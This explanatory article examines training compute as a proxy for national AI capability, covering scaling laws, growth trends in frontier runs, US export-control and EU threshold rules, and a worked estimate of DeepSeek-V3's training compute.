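# The compute used in frontier training runs as an indicator of national AI capability

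## What is training compute, and how can it stand for a country's AI capability?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations computers perform to produce an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Leading developers have used more compute with each generation of models, and the models have become more capable. Analysts and governments therefore often treat the size of a country's largest training runs as a sign of how advanced that country is in AI.

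### What happens in a training run

Most of the models in question are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Such a model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that start out more or less random and are adjusted during training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous collection of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Each adjustment takes little computation, but a modern run processes trillions of tokens, and the total number of operations grows with both the number of parameters and the length of the text.

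Next, in post-training, the developer refines the model on smaller, selected sets of examples, or has it attempt tasks and reinforces the attempts that score well, a method called reinforcement learning. Once the model is in use, the computation behind each answer is called inference. A single inference takes far less compute than training. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a trillion times the roughly 3 × 10^11 FLOP needed for one inference. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues cite these figures in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) and add that, with hundreds of millions of users, inference can still use more compute in total than training.

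People also use "compute" loosely to mean the hardware itself, which can confuse training compute, an amount, with a chip's speed, a rate measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Pistillo and colleagues compare the amount to the distance a car has travelled and the rate to its speed. The peak figure on a chip's data sheet is like the car's top speed, which it doesn't sustain for a whole journey.

Training compute is so large that people write it in powers of ten, which can make big gaps look small. For example, 10^27 FLOP, a threshold that forecasters now ask about, is a hundred times as much as 10^25. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a large training run. At that rate, ten thousand chips would complete 10^25 FLOP in about a month. They would need almost eight years to complete 10^27, and doing it in a month would take a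 million chips.

There is no agreed standard for what to include in the total, so two honest figures for the same system can differ. Pistillo and colleagues note that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out earlier test runs and post-training. The European Union's AI Act counts all compute used before release to make the model more capable, including compute for fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. What counts as a separate model is also a matter of convention. Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps the main public data set on training runs. Its study *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

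### What "national AI capability" can mean

An indicator is a measurable quantity that stands for something that is hard to measure directly. For instance, economists have used satellite measurements of a region's brightness at night to estimate its economic output where official statistics are poor. This works as long as light and output move together, but economists can't tell from the light alone when that stops being true.

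National AI capability needs a stand-in such as training compute partly because the phrase covers at least three different things. It can mean what the best model made by a country's developers can do today, for example in mathematics or programming. It can mean the ability to make the next model, which depends on the chips, electricity, engineers, data and money the country can gather over the coming years. Or it can mean the ability to run AI at scale across the economy and the state, so that firms, hospitals, ministries and armed forces use it. A country might do well in this third sense with models built by foreign developers.

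The size of the largest training run is most informative about a country's best current model, because the compute went into that model or a close relative. It is weaker evidence about the next model. A completed run shows that a developer once had enough chips and the skill to use them together, but an export ban may since have cut off the supply, or a rival with more chips may have chosen to spread them over many smaller projects. The size of the run is very weak evidence about use at scale, because serving millions of people takes inference compute and organisations willing to change how they work.

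Europe's AI models are closer to the frontier than one would probably guess from its share of computing infrastructure alone. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) assess the continent separately on models, data, compute, capital, energy, elite talent and the spread of AI through the economy. They put European companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier in models, although Europe hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. They describe adoption as mixed, and probably somewhat behind the United States.

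"National" also needs a definition, because a company can rent chips on another continent. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* that companies could get around US restrictions on chip sales to China through data centres in third countries. The new rule depends on where the customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters, according to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The same approach suits a comparison of countries' best models, which is a different task from counting the chips on a country's soil. A run belongs to the country where its developer has its headquarters, wherever the chips are.

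### Why compute, when there are other indicators

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, come closest to measuring the best model itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses them to compare Chinese models with American ones. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and in July it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model about six months older. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, which reports both findings, also mentions a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, that topped a major coding leaderboard in July, ahead of leading American systems. The measured gap therefore depends on the test. Benchmarks also require a finished model that testers can access, so they can't cover a training run still under way or a model that a company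 keeps to itself. Developers can also tune a model to do well on familiar tests.

Publications and patents are easy to count and go back decades, but they measure research activity rather than capability, and the leading developers no longer publish the most important details. Patent offices also differ in what they accept. Investment is a better indicator, but a dollar buys different amounts of computing in different countries, especially where export controls have made the best chips scarce, and companies drop some of the plans they announce. A country's stock of AI chips is a good guide to its ability to train the next model and to run AI at scale. The stock limits the size of the largest training run but doesn't show how close any developer has come to that limit, because the chips have many owners and uses.

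Compute has practical advantages over all of these. It is a physical quantity, so figures for runs in Hangzhou and Texas are in the same unit and need no conversion. Outsiders can estimate it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips used and the length of the run. It is also available early, because a developer has to plan the compute before a run begins, months before anyone can test the result. Pistillo and colleagues list similar advantages for regulators, noting that compute is indispensable to training, is objective, and can be estimated beforehand and verified afterwards. These advantages matter only because compute is related to capability, through regularities called scaling laws.

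Compute is an early indicator of capability, but it measures an input. A careless developer can use 10^26 FLOP to train a mediocre model, and the failure would show up in benchmark results but not in the compute figure.

### Who relies on it

Forecasters use training compute to stand for AI capability because they can project it from past trends. Epoch AI, which calls compute "a useful proxy" for capabilities, first estimates the largest training run of each future year from spending on the computing cluster, computing speed per dollar, and the length of the run. It then assumes that the year's other models will be distributed below that maximum as in past years, and counts how many exceed a given threshold. The first model in its data set above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Its central projection is about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of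 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, though its cautious and aggressive scenarios for 2027 range from about 10 to 80. The data set includes only publicly known models. That gap is tolerable in a count of commercial products but more serious in a comparison of states, which may have reasons to keep a run secret.

A fixed compute threshold soon stops distinguishing the leading countries, because the number of models above it grows quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives 90 per cent intervals of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Grok-3 was the only model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data when it appeared, but if a country's developers first cross that line in 2028, theirs will be one of many models above it. By contrast, if the threshold moves to include every model within a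 factor of ten of the largest run to date, the median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Comparing countries' largest runs at the same date therefore stays informative for longer.

US export-control officials have used the size of a frontier run to decide how many chips other countries may have. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025, capped the total chip performance that certain companies could install in each country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS set the caps one generation behind what it thought necessary to train the most advanced models. A January 2026 BIS rule limited shipments of a chip to China and Macau, as a condition of certain sales, to half the number shipped to US customers.

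Regulators have also written training compute into law as a threshold. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Two American federal measures set theirs at 10^26, but neither threshold is still in force. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for developers to report to the government on models above the threshold; President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule put export controls on the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models above the same threshold. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that this announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised clients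 that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. On 19 November 2026, the new BIS rule on remote access formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) both report that the rescission included the controls on model weights.

The replacement rule counts chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China and other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the official rating of chip speed. An H100 rates at just under 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the working speed assumed earlier, that many chips would perform roughly 10^25 operations in a year, so a year of rented computing at the American limit would be close to the European threshold for a single model. Washington has also restricted specific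 models. The National Law Review reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend foreign access to its two newest models.

### A filter for closer scrutiny

Pistillo and colleagues describe the proper role of a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and lawmakers did not intend these thresholds to measure danger. They argue that regulators cannot test a model before it exists, and that testing every existing model thoroughly would be wasteful. Compute is known in advance and rises with performance, and more capable models are more likely to have dangerous abilities that no one has seen before. A compute threshold therefore selects a small group of models for close examination. It also spares universities and small firms, because runs of that size cost millions of dollars and usually need specialised hardware. Any further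 requirements should depend on the examination. In the EU, a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

They acknowledge that training compute does not track every risk and cannot show precisely how harmful a model may be. Better algorithms could also let a much smaller run produce a dangerous capability, so they want any threshold to come with a way to update it. The AI Diffusion Rule made exceptions to its compute threshold based on a model's availability and power. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it exempted models whose weights anyone could download, and closed models less powerful than the best of these, even if they were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

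A regulator who uses a compute threshold to choose which models to examine can tolerate a good deal of error. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money before the examination clears the model. Missing a dangerous model is worse, but the regulator can lower the threshold or add other tests. Ranking countries by compute is more demanding because the analyst needs to know how far apart they are. If the largest training run in one country uses a fifth as much compute as the largest in another, its best model might be three months behind or two years behind. To estimate the gap, the analyst needs to know how compute translates into capability, and needs some reason to believe that the relationship is the same for developers in both countries.

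## Why does more training compute tend to give a more capable model?

The most careful measurements of how performance depends on compute come from experiments inside single laboratories. Researchers train dozens or hundreds of models by one method, vary the model size and the amount of text, and fit a curve to the results. These curves, called scaling laws, predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. A loss of 1.92, for instance, means that the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 15 per cent.

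### The original laws and a correction

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law, so multiplying the compute by a fixed factor always cut the loss by the same percentage. The exponent for compute was about 0.050, which means that ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11 per cent if the developer had enough text and chose the best model size. The design of the network mattered much less, and changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. This helps outsiders, who often know roughly how much compute a run used but not how the developer arranged the layers.

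Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much training text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, connects this advice with the development of very large models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They found instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters and which developers normally reduce during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which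 made training on less text look less effective than it is. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training a large model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, compared with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens for Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher.

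### A tenfold rise in compute, worked through

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their experiments in a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) models the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text in tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people's next words are never fully predictable. The N term is the loss added when a model is too small to represent all the regularities in human writing, and the D term is the loss added when it sees too little text to learn them, especially the rarer ones. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so more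 compute allows more parameters and more text, which reduces both terms. Theory for much simpler networks had suggested exponents of about 0.5, and the lower fitted values mean that extra parameters and text reduce the loss more slowly.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives the following results. The last column uses a later set of constants.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, re-fitted constants |
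|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.92 | 1.96 |
| 10^25 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| 10^26 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 1.80 | 1.88 |

The re-fitted constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), in which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart. They found that the original constants fitted those points badly because rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had biased the predictions and the fitting software had stopped before it reached the best answer. The original constants also implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods and the way they had trained Chinchilla. The re-fit puts the optimum at around 20, which supports their main conclusion. It also makes the gain from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP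 smaller, about 0.05 instead of 0.07.

With either set of constants, each tenfold rise in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Adding 10^24 FLOP to a run of 10^24 therefore lowers the loss more than adding it to a run of 10^26. This is why it makes sense to compare developers by the ratio of their compute rather than the difference.

The table's rows for larger runs are extrapolations. Hoffmann and colleagues compared models at fixed budgets of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and their only comparable runs at large scale were Chinchilla and Gopher. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions become less accurate as the predicted run gets further from the runs used to fit it. In *Skaling* (2026), a different formula predicted larger runs more accurately in most tests. There is good evidence that loss falls as compute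 grows, but the second decimal place of the loss predicted for a 10^26 FLOP run is unreliable.

### From loss to test scores

When the loss falls from 1.92 to 1.85, the part above the floor E falls by about 29 per cent, or by about a third with the re-fitted constants. The floor makes up most of the loss, and no developer can reduce it. Small gains per token also multiply over a passage, so with the original constants, the probability that the model gives to a typical passage of 100 tokens rises several hundredfold. The loss is also an average over mostly easy tokens, such as the end of a common phrase. Tokens that give the correct answer to a calculation are rare by comparison, so a model can improve a great deal at calculation while its average loss hardly changes.

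The formula puts the losses of Chinchilla and Gopher only 0.03 to 0.06 apart, depending on the constants, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and econometrics. Lower loss makes a model better on the whole, but a developer can't tell from the loss which skills will improve.

Researchers usually model the relationship between compute and benchmark scores as an S-shaped curve. Weak models score near zero after correction for guessing, strong ones score near 100 per cent, and scores rise fastest in between. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted such a curve to 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, allowing for release date and developer. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to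 MMLU, and found that ten times the compute raises a model's score from 10 per cent to about 20, from 50 to about 69, or from 90 to about 95. The same compute ratio can therefore produce a wide gap in scores on one test and almost no gap on a test where both models score near 100 per cent.

Scores vary widely around this curve. Compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45 per cent among those from ten major developers. Compute, release date and developer together explain 53 per cent. The rest comes from differences between individual models, such as how the developer fine-tuned them.

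Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. The best model at the start of their period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 per cent, and the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 per cent. They conclude that growth in compute alone could account for the whole improvement. This is the strongest evidence for treating large training runs as a sign of capability, but it has two weaknesses.

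OpenAI has not disclosed the compute behind GPT-4.5, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is eight times the compute of Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI lists as known. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute would explain a little under nine-tenths of the improvement on their curve, instead of all of it. The slope of the curve matters more. When they fitted only the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold rise in compute had about 60 per cent of the effect it had in the full sample. With that slope and the original estimate for GPT-4.5, compute explains about 70 per cent of the improvement. Compute remained the largest factor when they repeated the analysis without the models whose compute is an outside estimate. It probably explains most of the progress at the frontier in those years, though "all" is too strong.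 Their main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have since become standard.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows a similar pattern. Among models that share a recipe and differ mainly in size, larger ones tend to score higher, as the scaling laws would suggest. In Epoch AI's table, Meta's Llama 2 scores 94 with 7 billion parameters and 114 with 70 billion, although the 34-billion version scores slightly below the 13-billion one. Compute and score are less closely related across models with different recipes. Chinchilla scores 111 and Gopher 104, though both were trained with the same compute. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, scores 136.5, and Grok 3, trained with more than that, scores 138.7, but the difference is smaller than the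 uncertainty around either score.

### How fast the largest runs have grown

If loss falls steadily with compute, a developer who wants a better model can buy more compute. *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, OpenAI, 2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Using a larger data set, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) found a slower doubling time of about six months, which Epoch AI summarises as growth of about 4x a year from 2010 to 2022. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) gave doubling times of six months for notable models in general and seven months for the largest. Epoch AI now estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4x to 6x, which is a doubling every 5.2 months.

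The compute in a run depends on the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the run, so growth in any of them multiplies the total. Epoch AI attributes about 40 per cent of the growth to larger numbers of chips, or 48 per cent if it counts the five largest models at any time instead of the ten largest. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018. Better chips account for most of the remaining share, which is roughly a fifth to a quarter. Developers may also have improved utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out of the calculation.

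The number of chips has grown because companies have spent more. Rahman reports in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* that Google used 800 processors for a leading run in 2016, and Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Money and electricity limit this growth. Scharre reported that the cost of the largest runs was doubling about every ten months. A study of more than 500 AI supercomputers, quoted by Human Progress, found that their cost and power needs had doubled every year. If that trend continued, the largest one in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A one-gigawatt data centre also takes about two years to build.

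Better chips contribute more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that computing speed per dollar improves by about 1.35x a year. A developer can't do much to speed this up, because it depends on chip designers and manufacturers. A government can also cut a developer off from the newest chips.

The length of runs has the clearest limit. Frontier runs have become about 1.4x longer each year since 2020. But a company that starts a very long run commits itself to the chips and methods available at the start, and a rival that waits a few months can use better ones and still finish first. For this reason, Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

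Once training runs stop getting longer, their compute can grow only through greater computing power. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The largest runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips only by taking a larger share of it, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that this can't continue indefinitely. If runs stopped getting longer and their share stayed constant, the largest runs would probably grow at something like 2.5x a year instead of 5x. A tenfold increase would then take about two and a half years instead of 17 months, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be that far behind in run size.

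Capability has not followed this growth closely. Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before, yet it describes training compute as growing at a steady 5x a year throughout. The acceleration came at about the same time as reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. An analyst who watched only the size of the largest runs would have missed it.

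### From developers to countries

A scaling law shows what happens when one developer uses more compute with its own recipe, meaning its combination of network design, data and training methods. Kaplan and colleagues warn that some of their constants depend on how the developer splits text into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. Scaling laws also vary with the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Bi and colleagues (2024), who found that developers with better text should use fewer tokens per parameter, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports new constants fitted for a different collection of web text. There is therefore no single curve on which an analyst could place an American and a Chinese run to see which model is better.

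Gopher shows how much the training recipe can matter, even within one company. By the formula, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could have reached Gopher's loss with between a quarter and a half of the compute, so an outsider who judged Gopher by its compute alone would have overestimated its capability.

Mertens and colleagues measured such differences between developers by estimating how many times more compute a typical small developer would have needed to match each one's MMLU-Pro score. The figure is 2.3 for DeepSeek. Their coefficients imply about 7 for Alibaba's Qwen models and about 23 for 01.AI, a tenfold range among three Chinese developers. For American developers, the coefficients imply about 5 for Meta, 10 for OpenAI, and 60 for Microsoft and Nvidia. These estimates are rough. The one for OpenAI is statistically indistinguishable from no advantage, and the highest figures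 are for companies whose models in the sample were mostly small. Still, the estimates don't support using a single American or Chinese level of efficiency to convert a country's compute into capability.

Models from the same developer also differ in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for compute, date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. Suppose, for a rough calculation, that two countries' developers are equally good on average, that each country's best model is a random draw from this spread, and that the spread is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. A country with five times the compute would then have the better model about 78 per cent of the time, and one with ten times the compute about 87 per cent. These percentages may be higher for flagship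 models, because developers take more care over their largest runs and a country's best model is the best of several. A fivefold lead in compute is therefore good evidence that a country is ahead, but there could still be many exceptions.

Better engineers and data may also help explain why companies with larger training runs tend to have more capable models. Companies that can afford enormous runs can usually afford the best engineers and data too, so a large run is partly a sign of these other strengths. This makes compute a better indicator of capability as long as all three go together. Export controls can separate them by limiting a country's chips while leaving its engineers and data in place. In 2024 Scharre projected that developers confined to older chips could pay about ten times as much for training by 2027 if the controls were fully effective. Judging that country's developers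 by the relationship found among companies that can buy chips freely would probably underestimate them.

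## How is training compute calculated when a developer publishes the details?

Few developers state how much compute a training run used. Some publish the size of the model and the amount of training text, which lets an outsider calculate how many operations the training required. Others publish the number of chips and how long they ran. An outsider can then calculate how many operations the chips could have performed at full speed, and reduce that total because chips rarely run near full speed for long. DeepSeek published all of these details for DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024, so an outsider can apply both methods to that run and compare the results.

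### Counting the operations

The usual formula for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes during training.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. The chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, the training software starts from the error in the prediction and works back through the layers of the network to find out how to adjust the parameters. At each layer, it calculates how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed and how it would change if the layer's inputs changed. It needs the second result for the layer before. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep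 learning models* puts each of these calculations at about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter. Adjusting the parameters adds few operations per token, because developers usually do it only once for a large batch of tokens.

Some software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, because chips perform the pair as a single instruction. Chip makers usually count the pair as two operations in their speed ratings, and Epoch AI also counts it as two. Mixing the two conventions makes the result wrong by a factor of two.

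Kaplan and colleagues used this formula in their scaling-law experiments and left out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the tokens before it. Attention takes more computation as passages get longer, but the formula depends only on parameters and tokens. Under their fuller formula, attention adds about S/(12 × d) of the simple formula's result, where S is the length of the passage in tokens and d is the network's width, or how many numbers it uses to represent each token. At a width of 8,192, attention would add about 4 per cent for passages of 4,096 tokens and more than double the total for passages of 131,072 tokens.

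These percentages are rough. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) uses an attention term of the same size, but the term in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) is twice as large. Leaving out attention still usually makes little difference in pre-training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts attention at about 2 per cent of the operations in a recent pre-training run, in which tokens could attend only to their own document.

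If a developer trains on the same text twice, every token counts twice, so the calculation needs both the size of the data set and the number of passes through it. Post-training compute is counted separately. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates the attempts that the developer scores, which takes forward passes that the formula doesn't cover.

Researchers don't always count parameters in the same way. A language model first looks up each token in a table of parameters, and a lookup needs no arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues left these tables out of their parameter counts, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them (*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, 2024). The choice matters for very small models, where the table can be larger than the rest of the network, but it hardly matters for frontier models.

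### Active parameters and total parameters

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its designers split much of the network into separate blocks called experts. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, explain that the model sends each token to 8 out of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. The other experts do no work on that token, so they add nothing to the count. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

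6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, give a more exact figure of about 250 billion FLOP per token for passages of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion from the formula. Attention probably explains most of the difference. Their figure raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula can also overestimate. For an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters, all of them active, it gives 432 billion FLOP per token, while Zhao and colleagues give 394 billion. Errors of 10 or 15 per cent hardly matter when comparing runs that differ by a factor of five or ten.

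The most common serious mistake is to put all 671 billion parameters into the formula, which gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times the correct figure. The mistake is easy to make because people usually describe a model by its total size. The total is correct for a dense model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses every parameter for every token. Specialist software can make the same mistake. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the computer systems that train and run language models, uses the total when it has no figure for active parameters.

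This mistake would reverse the ranking of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI puts Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 11 times the correct figure for DeepSeek-V3, but the inflated figure would make DeepSeek's run more than 50% larger than Llama's. It would also put DeepSeek-V3 far above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, when the run used about a third of that amount.

### Counting the hardware

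The second method starts from the chips:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with US export rules, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as an H100 with slower links to neighbouring chips (400 gigabytes a second instead of 900) and slower 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than language model training requires. In 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training, it matches the H100's peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s.

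Pre-training took 180,000 chip-hours for each trillion tokens, or 2.664 million for all 14.8 trillion. With 2,048 chips, that is about 54 days. At peak speed the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations in that time. Dividing the operation count by this maximum gives the utilisation, which depends on how one counts the operations:

| Method of counting | FLOP per token | Total FLOP | Implied utilisation (16-bit peak) |
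|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, 37 billion active parameters | 222 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 35% |
| Zhao and colleagues' figure | 250 billion | 3.7 × 10^24 | 39% |
| Formula, all 671 billion parameters (mistaken) | 4,026 billion | 6.0 × 10^25 | 628% |

An analyst who knows the chip-hours can catch the mistake in the last row, because it implies that the chips ran at six times their peak speed, which is impossible.

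The calculation tests whether DeepSeek's figures are consistent, but it doesn't give two independent estimates of the compute, because it uses one method to find the missing number in the other. The implied utilisation of 35 per cent is well within the 30 to 50 per cent that Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives as typical for large training runs. If DeepSeek had reported a third of the hours, the implied utilisation would have been above 100 per cent, which is impossible. A smaller understatement could go undetected. If the run had really taken 50 per cent more hours than DeepSeek reported, the true utilisation would have been 23 per cent, which is low but possible.

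DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-V3, so anyone can count the model's parameters. Outsiders must rely on the company's figures for tokens and chip-hours, although engineers can compare the hours with the speed of other systems training the same model. According to ezyang's *DeepSeek-V3*, version 6.0 of MLPerf, an industry benchmark for AI hardware and software, included the model as a test of large-scale pre-training.

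### Why utilisation is hard to guess

Chips fall short of their peak mainly because they wait for data from memory or from other chips. Spreading a model over thousands of chips makes this worse. DeepSeek's engineers also had to work with the H800's slower links. Zhao and colleagues report that up to 20 of the processing units on each chip handled communication during training, which left fewer for arithmetic.

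Utilisation varies a lot between runs. Epoch AI's examples include about 25 per cent for GPT-3 and 56.5 per cent for LaMDA, a Google language model. Newer chips don't guarantee a higher figure. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21 per cent for a pre-training run on Nvidia's B300 chips once the run had settled down, but 18 per cent on average, because the system ran slowly after each restart. An outsider who knew the chips and hours for that run but assumed 40 per cent would have estimated more than twice the true compute. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

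Even a utilisation figure from the developer can be ambiguous. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. If it recalculated all of them, the chips would perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. Model FLOPs utilisation, the usual measure, leaves out this repeated work because it depends on the software and not on the model. Hardware FLOPs utilisation includes it. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) reports model FLOPs utilisation of 56.3 per cent and hardware FLOPs utilisation of 57.0 per cent for a model with a trillion parameters. The two figures are close because the paper's method avoids most of the recalculation. With older software the gap could be much wider, and an analyst who used hardware FLOPs utilisation would overstate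 the compute relative to the 6ND formula.

### What 8-bit arithmetic changes

DeepSeek performed much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up half as much memory as 16-bit numbers and are less precise. This doesn't change the operation count, because a multiplication counts as one operation at either precision, and the model still had 37 billion active parameters and processed 14.8 trillion tokens.

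Using 8-bit calculations raises the peak speed, because an H800 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The run's utilisation is about 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak, or 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak. Neither percentage is quite right, since DeepSeek kept some of the calculations in 16-bit form, but 35 per cent is more useful for comparisons because most published figures use the 16-bit peak.

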